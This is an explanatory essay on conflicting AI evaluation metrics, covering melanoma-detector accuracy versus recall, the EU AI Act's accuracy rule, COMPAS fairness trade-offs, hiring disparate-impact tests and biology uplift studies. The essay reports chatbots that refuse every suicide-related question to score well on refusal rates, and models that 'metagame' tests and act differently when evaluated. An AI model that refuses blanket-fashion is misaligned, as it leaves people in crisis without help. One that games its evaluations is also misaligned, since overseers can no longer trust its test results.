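# Governing AI systems when evaluation metrics give conflicting verdicts

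## Why two sound tests of one AI system can disagree

An evaluation metric is a defined way of measuring an AI system that produces a number or grade. AI companies use metrics to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. Regulators use them to judge whether a product may be on the market, and outside testers publish them so others can check a developer's claims. Most major systems undergo several such measurements. Sometimes two competent measurements support opposite decisions, and the people responsible must choose between them or find a rule for combining them.

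Suppose a clinic has photographs of 10,000 moles, 100 of which are melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. Two AI models examine the photographs. Model A flags nothing, so it labels the 9,900 harmless moles correctly, and its accuracy (the share of all labels that are right) is 99%. Model B flags 90 of the melanomas and 500 harmless moles. It correctly labels those 90 melanomas and the 9,400 harmless moles it leaves unflagged, for an accuracy of 94.9%. Model A has the higher accuracy, but its recall (the share of melanomas found) is zero, while Model B's is 90%.

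| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, of 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Harmless moles flagged, of 9,900 | 0 | 500 |
| Accuracy (share of all labels that are right) | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Recall, or sensitivity (share of melanomas flagged) | 0% | 90.0% |
| Specificity (share of harmless moles cleared) | 100% | 94.9% |
| Precision (share of flagged moles that are melanomas) | undefined | 15.3% |

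*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) opens with a commercial skin cancer app advertised with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as high.

### The basic terms

A threshold is the value at which a result changes what must be done. A verdict is the outcome of comparing a result with a threshold. If the clinic's purchasing rules require accuracy of at least 98% and recall of at least 80%, Model B fails on accuracy and passes on recall. From here on, "conflict" means a case like this one, where two sound metrics give opposite verdicts on the same system.

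A miss is a melanoma that the model clears, and a false alarm is a harmless mole that it flags. Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of dangerous cases that a test flags. Specificity is the share of safe cases that it clears. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, here 1%.

The same terms apply when an AI system is what is being tested. The safety test takes the place of Model B, and AI systems take the place of the moles. A miss is a dangerous system judged safe, and a false alarm is a safe system judged dangerous. The arithmetic is the same, but nobody has 10,000 AI systems already known to be safe or dangerous on which to measure a safety test's sensitivity.

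"Sound" here means valid. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of a test score. Validity therefore depends on the claim as much as on the test. An accuracy of 99% supports the claim that Model A labels most moles correctly, but not the claim that it can detect melanoma, so a clinic that wants a screening tool can disregard that score and any conflict between it and A's other results.

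Model B is harder to judge. It misses ten cancers, and about 85 of every 100 patients it refers to a dermatologist are healthy. The clinic needs to know both how many cancers the model misses and how the dermatologists will spend their time. Recall is a valid measure of the first, and precision is a valid measure of the second.

A score can also be valid for ranking systems but not for certifying them. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* cites work from 2019 in which researchers built fresh test photographs for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, yet the models kept almost exactly the same order. The old scores had ranked the models well but overstated how often they would be right on new photographs. This error matters to an institution that compares a score with a fixed threshold, because the comparison depends on the score's level.

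### Four sources of disagreement

Metrics can disagree because they measure different things, measure the same thing under different conditions, or weigh errors differently, or because one of the results is due to chance. Finding out which cause applies is useful because the remedies differ.

Two sound tests of one AI system can disagree because they measure different things. In August 2026, the independent evaluator Transluce published a study of how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. It ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants and scored 14 behaviours separately. In tests through the API, the interface that software developers use to call a model directly, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for a group of older ones. But recent models were still willing to help with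 creative writing when the details suggested that the story was about the user's own suicide. A model can therefore pass on one behaviour and fail on the other, and both results are correct. A written biology test and a laboratory trial can disagree for the same reason.

Two sound tests of one AI system can disagree because they run it under different conditions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured how often two of them acknowledge other points of view. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so less often than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, through the API (41.4% against 45.7%), but more often on the consumer site claude.ai (60.2% against 52.9%), where the model has standing instructions to treat viewpoints even-handedly. Whether the new model is an improvement therefore depends on where people use it. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises outside researchers against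 testing the API to judge risk in a consumer chatbot. That settles which test to use for a decision about the chatbot alone, but it does not help someone who has to approve one model for both uses.

Being tested can also change how a model behaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models prone to "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in everyday use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look good in tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in everyday use, so the test remained somewhat useful for comparing models.

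A change in the base rate can reverse a verdict even when the models stay the same. In a specialist clinic where 10% of moles are melanomas, Model A's accuracy drops to 90%, while Model B's is about 94.5% if its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. The two models are equally accurate at a base rate of about 5.3%. Above that, B has both higher accuracy and higher recall.

Two sound tests can disagree because they weight errors differently. Accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a needless referral as one error each. Suppose instead that a miss is *w* times as bad as a needless referral. A's errors then have a total weight of 100*w*, and B's have a total weight of 10*w* + 500. B is the better model if 90*w* is greater than 500, which means that a miss is more than about 5.6 times as bad as a needless referral. Most people would set *w* far higher for a cancer that can kill, but this is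 a value judgement that testing cannot settle. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that choosing any such number means assuming that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which is itself ethically controversial.

Developers of AI safeguards often have to decide which errors should count. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter for Understanding AI describes asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and having a safety filter move the conversation to a less capable model. A count of frustrated users would include this as an error, but a count of dangerous requests that got through would not. Anthropic accepted such false alarms, while working to reduce them, because without safeguards the model had the same hacking abilities as one the company had held back from the public. Fairness metrics, which compare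 errors across groups of people, raise a similar dispute over which errors should count.

### Telling noise from a real conflict

Every test uses a limited sample, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval: a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the test, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For a score *p* measured on *n* cases, a common approximation is

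*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Model B's accuracy, measured on 10,000 moles, is 94.9% ± 0.4 points. Its recall, measured on only the 100 melanomas among them, is 90% ± 6 points. Even a large test can therefore give an imprecise estimate of how often a model detects a rare danger.

Now bring in a third model, C, which finds 87 of the 100 melanomas and raises 400 false alarms. On recall, B leads by three points. On specificity, C leads by one point (96.0% against 94.9%). The figures look like a conflict, and the larger gap looks like the more important one. The intervals suggest otherwise:

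- For recall, B's interval runs from 84% to 96% and C's from 80% to 94%. They overlap almost entirely, so B's lead may be luck.
- For specificity, B's interval runs from 94.5% to 95.4% and C's from 95.6% to 96.3%. They do not overlap, so C's lead is very probably real.

The clinic has good evidence that C raises fewer false alarms, but no good evidence yet that B finds more cancers. Two models' intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is real, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. For B's recall minus C's, that interval runs from about −6 to +12 points. It includes zero, so the test has not shown that the models differ in recall.

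More data would settle that question. With 10,000 melanomas instead of 100, the margins would shrink to a tenth of their size. A three-point gap that persisted would then clearly be real, and the clinic would have a true conflict between B and C. If the gap vanished, there would be no conflict. More data would not resolve the disagreement between accuracy and recall over A and B. With a million more moles from the same population, A would still have about 99% accuracy and zero recall, with narrower intervals around both. In general, more data does not resolve disagreements that come from measuring different things, testing under different conditions or using different weights.

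By the same check, if each Claude score rested on 1,000 prompts, the margin of error on the difference between two scores would be about 4.3 points. Sonnet 5.5's 4.3-point deficit through the API would be right at that margin, while its 7.3-point lead on claude.ai would be well outside it. Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple tests with a single question and answer, and at least 100 for complex conversations. At a score of 90%, the margin of error is six points either way with 100 items and just under two with 1,000.

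A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the test photographs include hardly any dark skin, adding more photographs of the same sort will narrow the interval, but the estimate will still be wrong for dark-skinned patients.

### "Appropriate" accuracy in the EU AI Act

European law leaves most of these questions open. The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", along with robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems are those that can significantly affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and an AI melanoma detector would probably be one. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Legislators postponed the original dates partly because the technical standards were late, according to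 Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

In the Act, accuracy means how well a system performs the task its developer designed it for, which is broader than the percentage of correct labels. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices a developer has to make before anyone can call that performance appropriate, and each can change the verdict on Model B.

- *Which metrics to use.* On accuracy B loses to a model that does nothing, and on recall it wins easily.
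- *How to balance several metrics.* A developer can merge recall and precision into one score, such as the F-score, or report them separately. A merged score is easier to compare with a threshold, but it hides the weighting. An auditor who sees only the F-score will struggle to work out how much a miss counted. Separate scores are more transparent, and the weighting then returns in the choice of a threshold for each.
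- *How to measure them.* The test data have to resemble the patients on whom doctors will use the system, including combinations such as age, sex and ethnicity together. Small groups make this difficult. If eight of the 100 melanomas belong to one group and B finds seven, its true recall for that group could plausibly lie anywhere from about 53% to 98%.
- *Where to set the threshold.* Developers can compare the system with an average dermatologist or with the best one, and can ask it to win on one metric or on all. They must also decide how to treat uncertainty. Against a recall threshold of 85%, Model B passes on its score of 90% and fails if the whole interval, which begins at 84%, has to clear the bar.

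The Act requires developers to list their metrics in the technical documentation, justify them, and report accuracy for relevant groups of people. They must also declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. But the Act doesn't specify which metrics to use, set numerical thresholds, or explain what a good justification looks like. A European standard on accuracy and robustness is in preparation, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to deal mainly with procedure. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, similarly treats documentation of accuracy as a yes-or-no question but leaves the suitability of thresholds for the intended use to judgement in context.

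In most cases the developer makes that judgement first and assesses its own compliance, although some products, including medical devices, need an outside assessor. The makers of Models B and C could each choose a different headline metric, give a respectable reason for it, and claim appropriate accuracy. An assessor or a national authority could object, but the Act does not rank the metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the uses are too varied for a uniform threshold to work, so they do not regard this openness as a drafting mistake. Their remedy is careful documentation and authorities with the expertise to question it.

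### When refusing looks safe

Some metrics can reward the wrong behaviour in chatbots. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), a set of recommendations, starts from the observation that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on tests somebody built. One popular score is the refusal rate, the share of risky requests that the model declines.

A model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm gets an excellent refusal rate, but it also turns away people who need support or a crisis line number. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's conclusion that when a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure".

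Such a chatbot earns a perfect score for caution by treating everything as dangerous, much as Model A earns high accuracy by flagging nothing. But while a needless referral for a harmless mole takes some of a patient's time and causes some worry, a chatbot's refusal may leave a suicidal person alone. Both of the chatbot's errors can end in a death, so nobody can decide how to weight them by assuming that caution does little harm.

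Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model goes along with harmful requests and how often it rejects requests it should answer. It also recommends testing longer conversations, since a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell an improvement from noise. This is good advice and will expose many bad tests, but it also leaves the developer with at least two numbers. A new version may comply with fewer harmful requests but also turn away more people in distress, with both changes well outside the margin of error.

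Somebody then has to decide whether to release the system. A company can first try it on a small group and watch what happens. A regulator, as Koyejo points out, cannot experiment in the same way, and when it wrongly lets a system through, the harm falls on people who had no part in the measurement. It is also hard to find a compromise between release and refusal. The institution therefore needs a rule for making one decision when it has good reasons to believe both of two conflicting verdicts.

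## Fairness tests that cannot all be passed

Some fairness tests are mathematically incompatible when the groups they compare have different base rates, so no realistic system can pass them all, even with more data. The best-known example is a score that American judges consult to assess the risk that a defendant will commit another crime.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial risk assessment made by Northpointe. Defendants in Broward County, Florida, answer its questionnaire when they arrive at the jail, and the software produces a risk score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants with their records over the next two years. In *Machine Bias*, it accused COMPAS of racial bias, and Larson, Mattu and colleagues explained the method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016).

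The reporters counted any score above 4 as higher-risk. The table combines their results with the base rates in the same data.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS rated higher-risk (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low-risk (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
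| Share of those rated higher-risk who reoffended (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled higher risk, while COMPAS gave lower-risk labels to a much larger share of the white defendants who did reoffend.

Northpointe relied on the last row, which shows that a higher-risk label was followed by a new offence about equally often in both groups. A judge who saw the label therefore had about the same reason for concern whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica replied that this was the view of the company's customers, mainly judges, and that things looked very different to people wrongly classified as future criminals.

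Both sides had their figures roughly right, but they measured different things. A judge wants to know how likely a person with this label is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely they are to be given that label.

A later correction to the data did not settle the dispute. ProPublica had included too many reoffenders in its dataset, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the overall two-year reoffending rate at 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The correction changes the predictive values, which depend on the base rate. It hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because the false positive rate is calculated only from non-reoffenders and the false negative rate only from reoffenders. A deeper problem is that "reoffended" in these data means "was arrested again". If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the base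 rates are distorted.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the gap ProPublica found follows from the property Northpointe was defending. Her argument uses the four quantities in the COMPAS table, each measured within one group: the base rate *p*, the positive predictive value PPV (precision in the melanoma example), the false negative rate FNR (one minus sensitivity), and the false positive rate FPR (one minus specificity).

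In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 350 of them, along with about 233 of the 500 who do not reoffend, so its false positive rate is 47%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 210 of them, along with 140 of the 700 who do not, so its false positive rate is 20%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool finds the same share of reoffenders in each, but people who do not reoffend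 are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

A designer can move the inequality but cannot get rid of it. Keeping the second group's results fixed, these are the options for the first:

| What the designer makes equal | What then differs | Group with *p* = 0.5 | Group with *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV (60%) and FNR (30%) | False positive rate | 47% | 20% |
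| FPR (20%) and FNR (30%) | Positive predictive value | 78% | 60% |
| PPV (60%) and FPR (20%) | False negative rate | 70% | 30% |

The middle row has equal error rates, which would satisfy ProPublica. But the same label would then mean a 78% chance of reoffending in one group and a 60% chance in the other, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the groups differently.

With the COMPAS base rates, predictive values and false negative rates, the formula gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, within a percentage point of ProPublica's figures. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a cut-off of 7, which some critics preferred because they thought ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low.

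### The general theorem

COMPAS produces a score, and the choice of cut-off might seem to be the source of the trouble. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, removed the cut-off and proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups.* Of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7, 70% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
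- *Balance for the negative class.* People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class.* People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups have equal base rates.

The proof uses the average score of reoffenders, *x*, and the average score of everyone else, *y*. The balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so *p* must be too. The exception is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, where the fraction is undefined and every prediction is certain and correct.

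This limit applies however the scores are produced. Kleinberg and his co-authors point out that a panel of human experts would face the same limit as an algorithm, but they do not recommend which condition to give up.

Chouldechova offers some help with that choice by considering what happens to people with a high score. Suppose a court gives high-risk defendants sentences 12 months longer than low-risk ones. Among people who will not reoffend, the average sentences of two racial groups would then differ by 12 months multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white ones. If a high score brings extra support instead of a longer sentence, a false positive is much less harmful and a false negative deprives someone of help, so it could be reasonable to apply different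 fairness tests to the same tool in the two uses.

### Two tests for a gap in hiring

A similar conflict arose in American employment law decades before AI hiring tools. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans workplace discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, the Supreme Court has read it to cover disparate impact, so a practice that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it disadvantages one group more than others and the employer cannot justify it. Courts and regulators therefore need a way to decide when a gap between groups is large enough to matter.

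Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Courts also use tests of statistical significance, which measure how surprising a gap would be if both groups had the same chance of being selected. Most courts treat a gap of about two standard deviations, which would arise by chance roughly one time in twenty, as enough evidence of adverse impact.

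| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Hired from group 1 | 5 of 10 | 5,000 of 10,000 |
| Hired from group 2 | 3 of 10 | 4,700 of 10,000 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 60% | 94% |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| Gap in standard deviations | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Statistically significant | No | Yes |

The ratio depends only on the size of the gap, while significance also depends on how many people applied. If the small employer kept hiring at rates of 50% and 30%, the gap would become significant at around 50 applicants per group, and the two tests would agree. The large employer's results would still conflict however many more people it hired at the same rates. Its gap is almost certainly real but small, so someone has to decide whether a small real gap should count.

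Both tests compare only selection rates, a criterion Chouldechova calls statistical parity. They do not use error rates, which an employer would struggle to calculate because it rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

### How the courts chose

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, faced the large employer's problem in *Stagi v. National Railroad Passenger Corp* (2010), an opinion that does not bind later courts. Amtrak required union employees to spend a year in their current post before they could apply for management jobs, and two women claimed that this rule held women back. Women's eligibility rate was 96.8% of men's, far above the four-fifths line, but the gap was 3.855 standard deviations. The trial judge ruled for Amtrak, partly because the gap was too small to have practical significance. The appeals court reversed, holding that a plaintiff does not have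 to show that a gap is large when it is clearly not due to chance.

The judges called it a close case, and the experts also disagreed about whether to combine the candidate pools. The women's expert combined 716 pools of possible candidates into one. Amtrak's expert compared men and women separately for each of about 600 vacancies, added up the differences, and found only about six fewer eligible women than parity would give, which was not significant. The appeals court saw good reasons to combine the pools, since larger numbers make it easier to rule out chance, but it left the choice between the two models for further proceedings.

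The First Circuit, another appeals court, reached the same answer on more lopsided numbers in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). The Boston police tested officers' hair for cocaine. Over eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests on black officers and cadets came back positive, against 30 of 10,885 on white ones. Black officers and cadets therefore failed at nearly five times the rate of white ones, but their pass rate was 99% as high. The four-fifths rule gives opposite verdicts depending on whether one compares failure rates or pass rates. The significance test gives the same verdict either way, because the gap is one percentage point, or 7.14 standard deviations, in both cases.

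The lower court had counted passes and ruled for the city. According to Califano and Kappelman (2012), the judge reasoned that the four-fifths rule is about selection, not exclusion. The appeals court reversed him on this point and declined to require practical significance. Maatman and Riley (2014) report two of its reasons: the four-fifths rule can produce arbitrary results, and the law had no other agreed measure of how large a gap must be. The judges also expected the significance test to screen out many trivial gaps, since proving that a small gap is real usually takes a large sample.

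That last reason is weak for AI hiring tools, which can screen enough applicants to make a trivial gap statistically significant. The court acknowledged that a million coin tosses with 50.1% tails would differ significantly from the results expected of a fair coin. Courts have also not been uniform. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), a case that the Third Circuit discusses, another appeals court disregarded a gap of 2.68 standard deviations. The black candidates' pass rate was 87% of the white rate, and the gap would not have been significant if two more of the 64 black candidates had passed.

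The preference for significance is easier to defend because a sensitive first test does less damage when it leads to a demand for reasons than when it leads straight to a penalty. Once a plaintiff has shown a disparity, the employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the plaintiff can then point to an equally effective alternative that does less harm. In *Jones*, the First Circuit accepted in 2016 that the hair test was job-related, but it sent the case to a jury to decide whether the police should have used follow-up urine tests to catch false positives, according to NT Lakis' *Hair Testing Ruling by First Circuit Illustrates Challenge of Defending Selection Practice*.

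### New York's audits and the federal retreat

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies a similar ratio to automated hiring tools. An employer may use such a tool to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the previous year. The auditor groups people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares how often each group scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

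Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 60% complies once it has audited the tool, published a summary of the results and given notice, although the published ratio may help someone sue under other laws. The summary must also give the number of applicants in each group, so an outsider can run the significance test that the law does not require.

Federal policy is moving away from disparate impact altogether. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argues that liability for unequal outcomes, regardless of intent, pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cites New Haven, which threw out a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a lawsuit. In its view,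 a disparity matters only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. It would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and would require plaintiffs to prove both that a specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists.

This is the executive branch's view, not a court ruling, and former leaders of federal equal-employment agencies dispute it. They argue that the Supreme Court has long treated Title VII's two kinds of claim as compatible, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises their criticism.

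Agencies have acted on the opinion or taken similar steps. The federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its civil service rules in July, and the Labor Department's repeal of its own version took effect on 26 October. On 16 October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, sent the White House a final rule for review that would rescind the interpretive parts of its version, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The EEOC had planned to finish the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027, but it had not published a final text by early December.

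The four-fifths rule therefore formally remains in place for private employers, though probably not for long. Title VII has not changed, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. Courts that already prefer significance tests can decide those claims without the rule.

The loss of data may matter more. The EEOC is also moving to abolish the annual reports in which larger employers break down their workforce by race and sex (Duane Morris, *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting*, 2026), and it plans a separate proposal to end the Guidelines' record-keeping duties. If employers stop recording applicants' race and sex, nobody can calculate either metric.

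### Should an institution keep metrics that contradict each other?

In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) argue against choosing one fairness metric as the right one and discarding the rest. In their view, different metrics reflect different people's ideas of fairness, so dropping a metric excludes the views of the people who hold that idea. Fairness also has no single definition, and each metric captures only part of it. Finally, they argue that training a model on several conflicting goals stops it from exploiting the quirks of any one of them, which helps it work in new settings.

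The argument from values is persuasive for COMPAS. If the county had looked only at predictive value, it would have missed the complaint of the wrongly flagged defendants, and a vendor free to choose its own metric could have kept that complaint hidden. The argument about training is less relevant here because it concerns how to build a model, while a court or regulator usually has to judge a finished model that someone else built.

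Dai and Xiao expect the objection that regulators need one clear standard. They reply that a regulator can set a tolerance for each metric and accept any system that falls within all of them. They cite Bell and colleagues, who studied 18 real datasets and found many models that were approximately fair on metrics that cannot all be satisfied exactly.

Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved a version of their theorem for approximate fairness. As the tolerances shrink, a system can meet all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Allowing a tolerance therefore works best when the groups already have similar base rates. With the COMPAS base rates of 51% and 39%, Chouldechova's formula allows predictive values of 63% and 57%, false negative rates of 40% and 34%, and false positive rates of 37% and 32%, so no gap exceeds six points.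 With base rates of 50% and 30%, a tool of similar quality would need a tolerance of about nine points.

A useless tool can also pass fairness tests that allow a tolerance. Suppose a tool misses 95% of reoffenders in both groups and has a predictive value of 60% in both. With base rates of 50% and 30%, its false positive rates are about 3% and 1%. The groups are within a two-point tolerance on every metric because the tool flags almost nobody, much like the melanoma model that classified every mole as harmless. A regulator that uses tolerances also needs a minimum standard of usefulness.

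Dai and Xiao say that suitable tolerances depend on the setting, and they propose documenting whose values each metric reflects. That would make the choice easier to challenge, but it would not settle what to do with a system that passes on one metric and fails on another. Under six-point tolerances, COMPAS would have passed on predictive value, with a gap of four points, and failed on both error rates, with gaps of about 20 points. Broward County could then have dropped the tool, kept it despite the failures, or tried to narrow the gaps by using a different cut-off for each race. Using different cut-offs would mean treating two defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

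## When biology benchmarks and a laboratory trial disagree

Some conflicts, unlike the COMPAS dispute, concern a fact that better evidence could settle. A well-studied example from biosecurity is whether AI models help people with no scientific training make a dangerous virus. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than without it.

Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much AI helps novices with biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did far better than novices without it on problems that can be solved at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks and found no significant difference between those with AI and those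 without it. A company that relied on the first study would have good reason to restrict its model's answers about biology, but the second seems to suggest that such restrictions would achieve little.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

Much of the concern about AI and biology rests on the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio. Its 322 questions are about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. According to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), SecureBio tried to write questions whose answers are not on the internet. Many depend on tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by working in a laboratory. Ho and Berg consider the test more informative about real risk than other common biology benchmarks. In one of those, models must find errors that the designers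 inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

To get a question right, a person or model has to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, according to Zhang and colleagues. Even with four statements, a random guess succeeds one time in 16. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Luca Righetti of the independent evaluator METR recalls that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of them in early 2025. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a 2026 Hindustan Times feature, reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists.

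A low score on this test is reassuring, because a model that cannot diagnose a failed experiment on paper is unlikely to be much use in a laboratory. Ho and Berg consider a high score ambiguous, since the model may know a great deal that a novice cannot put into practice. Companies could therefore use such benchmarks to rule out danger while models did worse than experts. Now that models do better, the benchmarks can no longer rule it out, and they were never good at proving it.

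### What the two studies found

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered written and multiple-choice questions, using AI for some tasks but not others. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single longer task, either with AI or with the internet alone. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

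Novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly compared with novices without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The headline result describes these novices as 4.16 times as accurate, but accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with AI scored 25.3%.

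AI did not help on every task. In one set of problems about designing a virus, novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference too small to tell which group did better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the AI had less to contribute because everyone working on those problems had received the key scientific paper.

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. One group could use AI and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory but received no protocols or training in the techniques. Staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The AI companies' safety filters were off, so the trial measured what the models could do without them.

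The five tasks modelled parts of the process of building a virus, using a harmless one. Three formed the core sequence, and the researchers registered completion of all three as their main outcome before the trial began. The table gives the results for each task from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | AI and internet (77 people) |
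|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core sequence. The *P* value was 0.759, which means if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. The AI group still did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Among participants who attended nearly every session, its lead in cell culture was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but this was one of many comparisons.

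### Why the results differ

Researchers in both studies used models from around mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models does not explain the gap. Their age does limit how far either study's results apply to the models people use today.

A more obvious explanation is manual skill. A written test cannot show whether someone can keep a sample free of contamination. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

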